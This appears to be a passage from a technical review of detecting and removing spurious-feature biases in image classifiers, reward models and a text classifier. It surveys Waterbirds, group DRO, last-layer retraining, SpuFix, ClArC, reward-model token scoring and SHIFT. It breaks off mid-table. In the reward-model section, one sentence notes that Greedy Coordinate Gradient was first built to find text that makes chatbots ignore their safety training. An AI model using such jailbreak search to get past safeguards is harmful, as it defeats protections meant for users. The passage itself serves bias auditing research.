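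The results depend on what the user knows about the function:

| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict the score? | Can they predict whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its errors | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
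| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is never steeper than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is one input times a weight plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in the middle column applies to approximate predictions as well as exact ones. For convex functions, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of a half.

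This example illustrates the row for weighted sums, which may seem surprising because a best input can reveal a linear classifier's weights. Let x₁ be the strength of a waterbird and x₂ the amount of dry land, both from 0 to 1. One classifier uses only the bird and scores x₁, while another uses only the background and scores 1 − x₂. Both give their highest possible score to a waterbird with no land, (1, 0), and their lowest to land with no waterbird, (0, 1). Those two inputs therefore don't show which classifier uses the bird and which uses the background, although the classifiers differ on a waterbird on land, (1, 1), which the first scores 1 and the second 0.

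This example relies on the limits of 0 and 1. If the limit were instead on the input's length, and negative values were allowed, the best inputs would be (1, 0) and (0, −1), which are easy to tell apart. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a constraint can make prediction possible for weighted sums. The constraint doesn't solve the problem for a deep network, whose score isn't a weighted sum of the pixels.

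The theorems rule out a guarantee that the pictures are reliable, but the pictures may still be useful. Geirhos and colleagues discuss experiments in which people who saw synthesised images predicted a unit's responses better than chance. This is compatible with the theorems, because a viewer's assumptions may happen to suit a particular unit, but the viewer can't know in advance whether they do. The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could plausibly learn, though nobody knows how often training produces them. The argument also applies to photographs selected for their high scores, since two functions can agree on their top five or ten photographs and differ elsewhere.

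The theory suggests that people should find simpler units easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 by measuring how sharply the search changed direction between its first steps. Units with straighter searches were easier to interpret (correlation −0.36 between the angle and interpretability, p = 0.001). The relation weakened when they included later steps, and they found no relation using another measure of straightness. They call the evidence preliminary.

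### Prototypes and path similarity

Tagade and Rumbelow wrote their paper partly to reply to a 2023 version of this work. They answer the theorems by saying that test sets have the same weakness, because two models can agree on every test photograph and still differ on a future one. This is true, but a random test set also gives an estimate of accuracy on photographs from the same source, with a margin of error that shrinks as the set grows. A best input is a single example chosen for being extreme, so it can't provide this estimate.

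Their reply to the path similarity result is an experiment. They made prototypes for 11 classes and compared each one's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. They did the same for individual photographs of that class and of other classes. These are the average correlations across all layers:

| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
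| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On Geirhos and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the ResNet-18 averages would put prototypes at about 1.4. Prototypes also seem to score much higher than the Fourier pictures, with 0.61 against 0.33 for "mosquito net" and 0.53 against 0.22 for "Alaskan malamute". The experiment therefore shows that maximising a logit does not inevitably produce the unnatural activations found earlier.

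Closeness to an average is a weak test of whether a picture is natural. Suppose one unit responds to produce and another to shopfronts. Half of the photographs of grocery stores give activations of (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, every real photograph is at a distance of 1 from the average. A picture that blends half-strength produce with a half-strength shopfront is at a distance of 0, so it scores as more natural than every photograph although it resembles none of them. Nguyen and colleagues were trying to avoid this sort of mixture. Geirhos and colleagues compared individual images with each other, which doesn't give blends this advantage.

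The measure also barely separates one class from another. Photographs of other classes scored 0.41 and those of the right class 0.50, so an advantage of 0.04 is hard to interpret. According to Tagade and Rumbelow, the raw values are close together through most of the network and diverge only near the end. They also set a stricter standard, that a prototype should be at least as close to the average as any individual photograph in every layer. This held in 38 of the 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of the 224 layers of InceptionV1.

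They had also tuned the search on this same similarity, but only for goldfish, so tuning alone doesn't explain the good results on other classes and on a second network. Still, a method tuned to match average activations should match them fairly well, and a good match is little evidence that its pictures predict the classifier's mistakes.

The altered photographs in *Feature Accentuation* also scored higher on path similarity than natural images did. However, the paper cautions that realistic images aren't necessarily good explanations. It adds that exposing a spurious feature may require a picture that departs from the original photograph, which the method's penalty discourages. A method that keeps activations close to normal could therefore hide the unusual input that would have revealed a bias.

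Tagade and Rumbelow concede they have no formal proof that prototypes consistently give useful insights for all models and uses. They also leave the problem of deliberately altered models unsolved.

### Forming a hypothesis and confirming it

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploration but not for confirmation, and advise combining it with other methods, such as looking at real photographs. If it produces a picture of a llama behind a fence, that is a good reason to collect photographs of llamas in open fields and of empty enclosures. If the classifier handles both correctly, the false alarm has wasted only an afternoon. The photographs are necessary because the picture can look the same whether or not the classifier relies on the fence.

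The gown study followed this order, and Tagade and Rumbelow describe feature visualization as a complement to numerical tests. But they also suggest that developers could use it to verify that a model has learned sensible features "and will therefore perform reliably in deployment". Feature visualization can't confirm this for the classifier max(3a, 2b), because its prototype could be a perfect llama in an open field and the classifier would still label empty enclosures "llama".

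## How is a bias removed, and what happens on the test built for it?

Suppose tests on real photographs have confirmed that a classifier labels empty fenced enclosures "llama". Its developers could change the training photographs, change what the training procedure minimises, replace only the last layer, or subtract the fence's contribution from the finished model's scores. Each approach has reduced reliance on a known bias in tests built to measure it, and in some cases accuracy on the worst-classified group of images rose by more than 40 percentage points. The approaches differ mainly in how much labelling they need and how much accuracy they lose on ordinary photographs.

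### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by pasting birds from one photograph collection onto landscapes from another. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have their usual background. Its 4,795 images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds have the unusual background.

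CelebA consists of real portraits and was already imbalanced. When the task is to tell blond from non-blond people, blond men are the smallest group, with only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits. The test set has just 180 portraits of blond men, so an accuracy of 90% on this group has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little.

Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy alongside an average that weights each group by its share of the training set. In that set, 95% of birds appear on their usual background, so the average favours a classifier that uses the background. If an ordinary classifier is right for 99% of birds on their usual background and 65% of the others, while a repaired one is right for 92% of both, the repair raises overall accuracy only where more than about 21% of birds have the unusual background.

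A high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is good evidence that a classifier no longer depends much on the background. We can't tell from it what the classifier depends on instead, because the groups are defined only by class and background. The test birds and landscapes also come from the same two collections as the training ones, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier would do on images from other sources.

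### Changing the training photographs

Tagade and Rumbelow proposed the most obvious repair, which is to collect the missing cases and retrain. Waterbirds shows what this could achieve, because researchers can paste the birds onto any background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same kind of network on several versions of the data. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when every training bird had its usual background, 73.8% when 95% did, and 91.9% when 50% did.

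They also tried removing the cue by training on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.2%, hardly better than after training on the biased photographs, presumably because a network that has never seen landscapes doesn't learn to ignore them. This suggests that, for the llama classifier, cropping fences out of the training photographs would help less than adding photographs of llamas in open fields and other animals behind fences.

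With natural photographs, somebody has to find or take the missing pictures. For ImageNet, Neuhaus and colleagues considered the easier option of finding the training photographs that contain each spurious feature and discarding them or giving them less weight. They rejected it because it would mean relabelling every affected class. Sorting the photographs by how strongly they show the feature would speed this up, but they still expected a lot of manual work.

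If every training photograph has a group label, developers can balance the groups without collecting more photographs. One way is to discard photographs at random until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves four groups of 56, or 224 of the original 4,795 photographs, yet worst-group accuracy reaches 89.1%, according to results compiled by Kirichenko and colleagues. On CelebA it reaches 85.6%. So few photographs are probably enough only because the networks had already been trained on ImageNet.

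Another way is to keep all the photographs but draw from each group equally often, so that each waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues found that this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about two points on both. But the network sees the same 56 waterbirds on land repeatedly and may memorise them.

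### Training for the worst group

Balanced sampling sets the importance of each group by its size, but the smallest group isn't always the hardest. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, sets it by how badly the network is doing. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Group DRO instead looks for

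θ* = arg min max_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights, L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, and the maximum is over all groups.

Sagawa and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that gives each group an importance, with all groups equal at first. During training it multiplies each group's importance by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the values to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network more strongly for photographs from groups with higher importance. Suppose two groups start at 0.5 each, with losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 1, the new values are 0.31 and 0.69, so the group with the larger loss now has more than twice the influence of the other.

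Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training photographs. Once the network fits all of them, every group's loss is close to zero and the algorithm has no worst group to improve. With standard settings, group DRO reached 100% accuracy on every CelebA training group but only 41.1% on the worst test group, the same as ordinary training.

The method worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues prevented the network from fitting the training set perfectly. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7%. Stopping training early had a similar effect. The penalty alone didn't help, since ordinary training with the same penalty scored 37.8%. A network that can't fit every photograph will misclassify some, and minimising the average loss puts many of those errors in the rare group.

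They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training photographs in the group and C is a constant, because networks tend to do worse on new examples from small groups. The best value of C on Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, the added term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

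After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, 3.4 and 5.6 points higher than balanced sampling. Its average accuracy was 93.5% and 92.9%, 3.5 and 2.0 points lower than ordinary training.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training photograph, but it doesn't need labels once the classifier is in use. Someone must therefore suspect before training starts that the classifier might rely on the background or gender. A method for discovering biases could help with this.

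### From discovered words to a retrained classifier

*DEXTER*, which searches for words whose generated pictures activate a class, includes an experiment that goes from discovery to repair:

1. Run the search four times for a class, each time excluding the words from earlier runs. For landbirds it returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for waterbirds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". For blond people it returned "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".
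2. Use CLIP, the model that matches images to text, to turn each word into a vector, and average the four vectors for each class.
3. Compare the photographs in the dataset with these averages. A landbird photograph that is closer to the waterbird words than to the landbird words goes into the group of landbirds on water.
4. Retrain the classifier with group DRO, using these groups in place of the true ones.

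The table compares the result with ordinary training, group DRO using the true group labels, and B2T (Bias-to-Text), an earlier method that takes its words from captions of misclassified photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 97.3 |
| Group DRO, true groups | 90.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
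| Group DRO, groups from B2T | 90.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Group DRO, groups from *DEXTER* | 91.3 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 92.0 |

Compared with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose by 43.6 points on CelebA and 27.9 on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell by 3.2 and 5.3 points, respectively. The discovered words worked about as well as the true labels. On CelebA, they gave 1.6 points lower average accuracy than the true labels and 1.3 points higher worst-group accuracy, a difference of only two or three photographs out of 180 if blond men are still the worst group.

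The groups don't have to be perfect. The words sorted the photographs with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.99 for one class but only 0.76 for the other. Sagawa and colleagues' supplementary experiments also suggest that group DRO can work well with imperfect groups.

B2T's words led to almost the same results, so most of the improvement comes from group DRO. The experiment shows that activation maximization can find words good enough to define the groups, but not that they are better than words found from the classifier's mistakes on real photographs. Activation maximization does have the advantage of not needing any photographs.

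The developers of *DEXTER* list it as the only method in their comparison that uses no data, but this applies only to discovering a bias. The repair uses the dataset's photographs and class labels, both to form the groups and to retrain. Someone who has only the finished classifier could learn that it associates waterbirds with harbours but couldn't fix it this way. Kirichenko and colleagues also note that virtually all methods in this field choose their settings using photographs with group labels, even when they train without those labels. Such photographs don't exist for a bias that nobody has labelled.

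Steps 2 to 4 also include no check that the words describe a spurious feature. In the CelebA experiment, "woman" and "girl" separate women from men, but "person" and "head" don't. If a search for a bird class returned "beak" and "feathers", the procedure would sort the photographs by how clearly they show the bird. A person should therefore read the words, and ideally test the suspected bias, before anyone retrains the classifier.

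### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that biased networks often learn the core feature well but don't use it enough. They trained one network on a version of Waterbirds in which 95% of the birds were on their usual backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test was 73.8%, but it scored 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds scored 94% on the grey images. Both networks had learned what the birds look like, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

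In the toy classifier with logit = 2 × object + 1 × background, the earlier layers measure the object and the background, and the last layer contains the weights 2 and 1. Changing the background weight from 1 to 0 removes the bias and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

Their method, called deep feature reweighting, does this as follows:

1. Train the whole network as usual on the biased data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the earlier layers fixed.
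3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which all groups are the same size, with a penalty that encourages it to set unneeded weights to zero.
4. Repeat step 3 with ten random balanced subsets, and average the resulting weights.

The balanced set came from validation photographs, which the network had not trained on. Reusing training photographs worked much worse, perhaps because the network already fitted them so closely that the remaining errors were uninformative.

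Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on both. These results are roughly as good as group DRO's, but the method needs group labels only for the validation photographs. Retraining the last layer on 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single graphics processor once the earlier layers have processed them.

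The approach fails if the earlier layers haven't learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the label, but the digit was much easier to recognise. When the digit matched the label in every image used to train the original network, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle well. When the digit matched in 99% of them, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone.

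A second limit of retraining only the last layer is that it only partly corrects a bias that affects the whole image. ImageNet classifiers tend to follow texture when an object's shape and texture suggest different classes. An ordinary ResNet50 followed shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Mixing ordinary photographs into the retraining set limited this loss to 1.5 points and still raised the share of shape-based choices to 30.6%.

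Later work tries to avoid using the balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that withholds a random set of training photographs, then retrains the last layer on them, giving more weight to those with a high loss. In these, the spurious feature often points to the wrong class. Mislabelled photographs also have a high loss, so the method could give them too much weight. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also aims for robustness without group labels.

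### Subtracting a feature from the score

Developers can also edit a trained classifier without retraining any of it. Neuhaus and colleagues do this with SpuFix, which builds on the components they used to find spurious features in ImageNet. If α_l(x) is the contribution of component l to the logit f(x) of its class, SpuFix replaces that logit with

f(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0)

where the sum is over the components that people marked as spurious for that class. It subtracts only positive contributions. If a photograph has a negative value for the feeder component, its score for "hummingbird" stays the same.

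One of their photographs shows a feeder without a hummingbird. The robust classifier gave "hummingbird" a probability of 0.94, and the feeder component contributed 5.7 to the logit. Subtracting that contribution would lower the probability to about 0.05 if the other logits stayed the same. It would divide the odds by e^5.7, or about 299, reducing them from about 15.7 to 1 to about 0.052 to 1.

Some photographs change less. Another feeder photograph also had a probability of 0.94, but a component of only 3.4. By the same calculation, its probability falls to 0.34, which could still be the highest of the 1,000 classes. A training photograph of the class "hummingbird" had a probability of 0.93 and a component of 1.7. Its probability falls to 0.71, so it would keep its label.

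SpuFix needs no labels beyond those made in the roughly 13 hours of inspection that produced the list of spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues can also transfer it to another ImageNet classifier. For each spurious component, they find the direction in the other network's last hidden layer that varies most closely with α across the training photographs of the class, and remove that direction's positive contribution.

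SpuFix raised the robust ResNet50's score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763, closing 36% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Stronger classifiers gained much less on Spurious ImageNet and lost at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. VOLO-D5 rose from 0.882 to 0.907 (21% of the gap), the ConvNeXt-L trained only on the 1,000 classes from 0.803 to 0.819 (8%), and BEiT-L from 0.921 to 0.927.

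This test favours SpuFix. Neuhaus and colleagues found the photographs by looking for high values of the same components that SpuFix removes, so removing them is bound to lower those photographs' scores. A feeder that doesn't activate the component would be less likely to enter the test set, and SpuFix wouldn't correct for it either. Photographs collected without using the components would be a fairer test.

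They consider part of the lost accuracy an improvement. In some test photographs of classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", cropping has removed the object, so the robust classifier could be right only by using the object's surroundings. This view is reasonable if the classifier is supposed to detect pucks, but someone who only wants to sort sports photographs is left with a less accurate classifier.

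Vitry and colleagues use a similar method that doesn't need anyone to label the features. They subtract the suspect patterns from a network's activations and rescale the result to the activations' original length. As described earlier, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Both results are far below the roughly 90% that retraining achieves, although the comparison is not exact because the networks and training settings differ. Overall accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.4% on Waterbirds, where half of the test birds have an unusual background, and fell slightly on CelebA.

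As a control, they removed the same number of patterns at random. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 43.7%, so the choice of patterns matters. On CelebA it averaged 45.4% with a standard error of 17.9 points, which is too uncertain to show that removing the chosen patterns worked better than removing random ones.

### Artefacts in medical images

In medical images, the spurious feature is often an object or mark unrelated to the disease, such as a ruler or a plaster next to a mole. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a family of repairs for such artefacts called ClArC (class artifact compensation). Each repair starts with a linear classifier trained to distinguish the network's activations on images with the artefact from those on images without it. This gives a direction in the network's activations that represents the artefact.

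Suppose images with a plaster have an average value of 5 along this direction, and images without one have an average of 1. Projective ClArC sets the value to 1 for every new image, so the network responds as if there were no plaster. This method requires no retraining. Augmentive ClArC sets the value to 5 for every image during brief retraining. The signal for a plaster is then always present and no longer helps to predict the diagnosis, so the network has to use other features.

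In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) combined these repairs with a search for artefacts and a test of the result. To find artefacts, they clustered heatmaps of the network's decisions or looked at the real images in which a particular internal feature mattered most. People then decided which groups of images showed an artefact. They found that a network estimating children's ages from hand X-rays used the "L" that radiologists place beside the left hand. Because every hand is scaled to a similar size, the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand.

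They also tested a method called RRR (right for the right reasons), which adds a penalty during retraining whenever changing the artefact's pixels would affect the prediction. RRR needs a mask showing where the artefact is, and their system draws one automatically using the artefact's direction.

For a controlled test, the researchers inserted a short text into some training images of one class of skin lesion, and later into every test image. The table gives accuracy on those test images in per cent. The researchers retrained only the last layers of each network.

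| Repair | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 35.6 | 30.2 |
| Projective ClArC | 19.1 | 34.4 | 29.8 |
| Augmentive ClArC | 21.0 | 45.3 | 79.4 |
| RRR | 32.4 | 75.7 | 65.9 |

Projective ClArC, the only one of these repairs that needs no retraining, made no useful difference. The other two helped a lot on some networks and very little on others. On the original test images, RRR lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points, and Augmentive ClArC lowered it by 3.5 points on EfficientNet-B0, where it had worked best. Pahde and colleagues think the signal from the text was too strong in VGG-16 for retraining the last layer to be enough. This is a counterexample to the claim in the title of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper that last-layer retraining is sufficient, although RRR and ClArC, unlike their method, don't use a balanced set.

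The gains were much smaller for a real artefact. When the researchers pasted plasters onto the test images, the best repair raised VGG-16's accuracy from 71.5% to 74.4%, and no repair gained a full point on the other two networks. Without plasters, VGG-16 scored 80.1%. A pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion, so some of the remaining gap may come from missing information rather than bias.

These experiments also show that a heatmap can make a successful repair look like a failure. After augmentive ClArC, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with the inserted text rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the share of its heatmap that fell on the text also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%.

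Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended the system to four medical datasets, including heart recordings, and to newer networks called vision transformers. To reduce labelling, they rank images by how far their activations point in the artefact's direction. Experts can then check the highest-ranked images first and use the corrected labels to improve the direction. They report finding and reducing both real and inserted biases in all four datasets. They caution that a network may represent valid and spurious features together, so removing the spurious ones could damage the valid ones. For example, the colours that indicate a dangerous mole may overlap with natural differences in skin tone.

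A classifier can also have several biases at once, and repairing one may leave the others mostly intact. In the 2023 experiments, VGG-16 relied on skin markings, plasters and rulers. After a repair aimed at the skin markings, the share of the heatmap on plasters, in images containing them, fell only from 45.5% to 35.0%. Two more rounds, aimed at plasters and then rulers, reduced that share to 15.7%. Over the three rounds, accuracy on the test images with each artefact rose by 0.6 to 3.1 points, and accuracy on the original images barely changed. Each round required someone to identify another artefact and build a test for it, so reliance on a fourth, unnoticed artefact would not show up in these results.

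## Does the method work for text classifiers and reward models?

Researchers can use activation maximization on text, but they have to search differently because a program can't adjust a word gradually, as it can the colour of a pixel. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and represent each token as a list of numbers. A gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise a score, but the changed numbers rarely match a real token. For very short texts, a program can try every possibility. For longer ones, it can use the gradient to suggest which tokens to swap, or a person can read the real passages that score highest.

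Much of the evidence here concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers to users. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. In the usual version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%.

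Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training is itself a search for the reward model's best inputs, whereas an image classifier may never receive anything like its best input in use. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so it may never produce the strangest high-scoring answers.

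### Scoring every one-token answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open-source reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 answers, and each model built on Meta's Llama 3 family scored about 128,000. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard.

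This avoids several problems of the image method. The top entry is the true maximum among one-token answers, so the search can't stop at a local peak, and no image prior adds content of its own. The full ranking also helps catch what the maximum alone would miss, because a second route to a high score would appear further down the list.

The highest-scoring answers were mostly pleasant words, but they differed between models. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity", and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

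The lowest-scoring tokens are more worrying. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, −11.31, above only a fragment of program code, while "freedom" scored 3.36. In the Gemma-based model, "blacks" was near the bottom, among slurs and words for violence. A search for high scores alone would have missed both. But "pathologist" had the same score as "blacks", so a very low score may be accidental.

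Two further results weaken another fair objection, that any group of people is an odd answer to this question. When Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared in the results for both the greatest thing ever and the worst. A model that only ranked things from good to bad would be unlikely to score the word so low for both questions.

The second result uses rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. In 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users, "Black people" ranked about 203rd out of some 7,500 items. The ten reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The site's users are an imperfect standard, because they are volunteers and see pictures as well as names. A more direct test would compare the scores of parallel terms, such as "Black people" and "white people",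 in the same sentence.

Christian and colleagues suggest that training the models to avoid harmful answers caused this, because identity terms may appear mostly in answers that people rejected. This is plausible but hard to check, because the training data is poorly documented.

The models' rankings also differed from each other. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two models on the EloEverything items was 0.55, which means that, ignoring ties, two models ordered about 78% of pairs of items the same way. The average correlation between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. An auditor therefore can't assume that a bias found in one reward model exists in another.

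Another reported bias, towards common words, is less consistent. For "the best thing ever", more frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models. But positive words are more common in English, and once the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in only two models. For "the worst thing ever", the effect was significant in seven models before the same control and in eight after it.

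### Longer answers

One-token answers are too short to show many of the known faults of reward models, such as high scores for long or flattering answers. But a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 65 billion possible two-token answers, so trying them all is impractical. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first developed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts from a placeholder string and repeatedly replaces tokens to improve the score, using the gradient to shortlist replacements.

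In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56. The search found that putting two asterisks on each side raised the score to 9.05. Double asterisks mark bold text in Markdown, so the model may be rewarding the formatting as well as the word.

With longer answers, the method has the same problems as it does with images. One search found an answer that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68. A search from a different starting text found an answer that scored 9.34, so at least one of the searches stopped short of the maximum. These texts are easier to read than the coloured static produced for images, but it is still hard to tell which part raises the score and whether it would do so in a normal answer.

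### Searching for a description of the bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for a description of a feature, such as "triple spaces between words", instead of one high-scoring text. They take pairs of answers to the same question that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they have feature A. They then calculate

R(A) = average of [score with A − score without A]

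J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with A

and count A as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model that stands in for people. Suppose adding a feature changes the scores of four answers by 1.0, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7, and the judge prefers only one of the four altered versions. Then R is 0.5 and J is 0.25, so the feature is a bias.

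This definition includes a test like the edited photographs described earlier, because language models create each pair by rewriting an answer with as few changes as possible. The search works on one topic at a time:

1. Six open language models answer questions on the topic, and the reward model scores their answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same question with their scores, and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
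3. A program estimates R and J for each proposed feature on a small sample of questions, and keeps those that best combine a high R with a low J.
4. A language model writes four variations of each surviving feature, and the program returns to step 3.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on a newer version of RewardBench. Its strangest bias came from questions about the assistant's political opinions. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error, and the search developed that into something else:

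| Round | Feature | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from one word to the next | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in every gap instead of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so only the variations exposed the bias. Extra spaces also raised the score on most other topics where users wanted a conversational answer in plain text.

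The reward model also favoured invented details, which matters more to users. For questions about made-up events, the search produced "a brief quotation attributed to a named official". The researchers suspected a more general problem, so they tested answers with invented details about the event. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. By the formula above, a 2.52-point lead corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that people would prefer the invented version.

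The researchers first tested their candidate biases on new questions, using rewriting models from three companies and a strict correction for the number of features tested. After they removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind, 17 candidates remained, from seven of the 20 topics. On a second set of new questions, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may include real but weaker biases, since the final threshold was strict, but losing that many still shows the value of confirming candidates on new data.

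Wang and colleagues also planted three biases, towards section headings, lists and cheerful openings such as "Sure", to see whether step 2 would propose them. It often did, even when they added a lot of random noise to the scores, but it worked best when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many did not. The rates are imprecise because there were only ten trials per condition. The full search can find some rarer features through variations, as it did with the triple spaces, but it has no reliable way to find a feature that is absent from the sampled answers. Selecting the best inputs from real photographs has the same weakness.

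The definition also excludes any bias that the judge shares. If both models score confident answers above accurate ones, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the search will discard the feature. Human judges would help, but they are expensive, and the bias may come from people's own mistaken preferences.

### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Neither study of reward models tried to remove the biases it found. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) detects a bias in a text classifier and then removes it, using a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The classifier sorts short professional biographies into professors and nurses. In its training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so gender predicts the label perfectly. Worst-group training can't help here, because the data contain no female professors or male nurses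 to give more weight to.

SHIFT relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations, each v is the fixed direction for one feature, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises large values of f, so only a few features are active for any piece of text. Each feature is then more likely to have one recognisable meaning. People recruited from a machine-learning community rated the features that mattered most for this task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for individual units.

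The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a simple linear classifier on the biased biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, as its input.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects. There were 67.
3. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature most, look at the words whose probabilities change most when the feature is off, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
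4. Set those 55 features to zero.
5. If desired, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

The passages in step 3 are best inputs selected from The Pile, a large and varied collection of real text. This variety probably reduces the main weakness of selected best inputs. In the biased biographies, a feature for women and a feature for nursing would be active in the same texts, so a reader couldn't tell them apart. In general text, the feature for women would also be active in passages about women who have nothing to do with nursing.

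Marks and colleagues tested the result on biographies from the same dataset, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives percentages. The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which would be 50% if the classifier ignored gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
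| Limited to 20 profession-related keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
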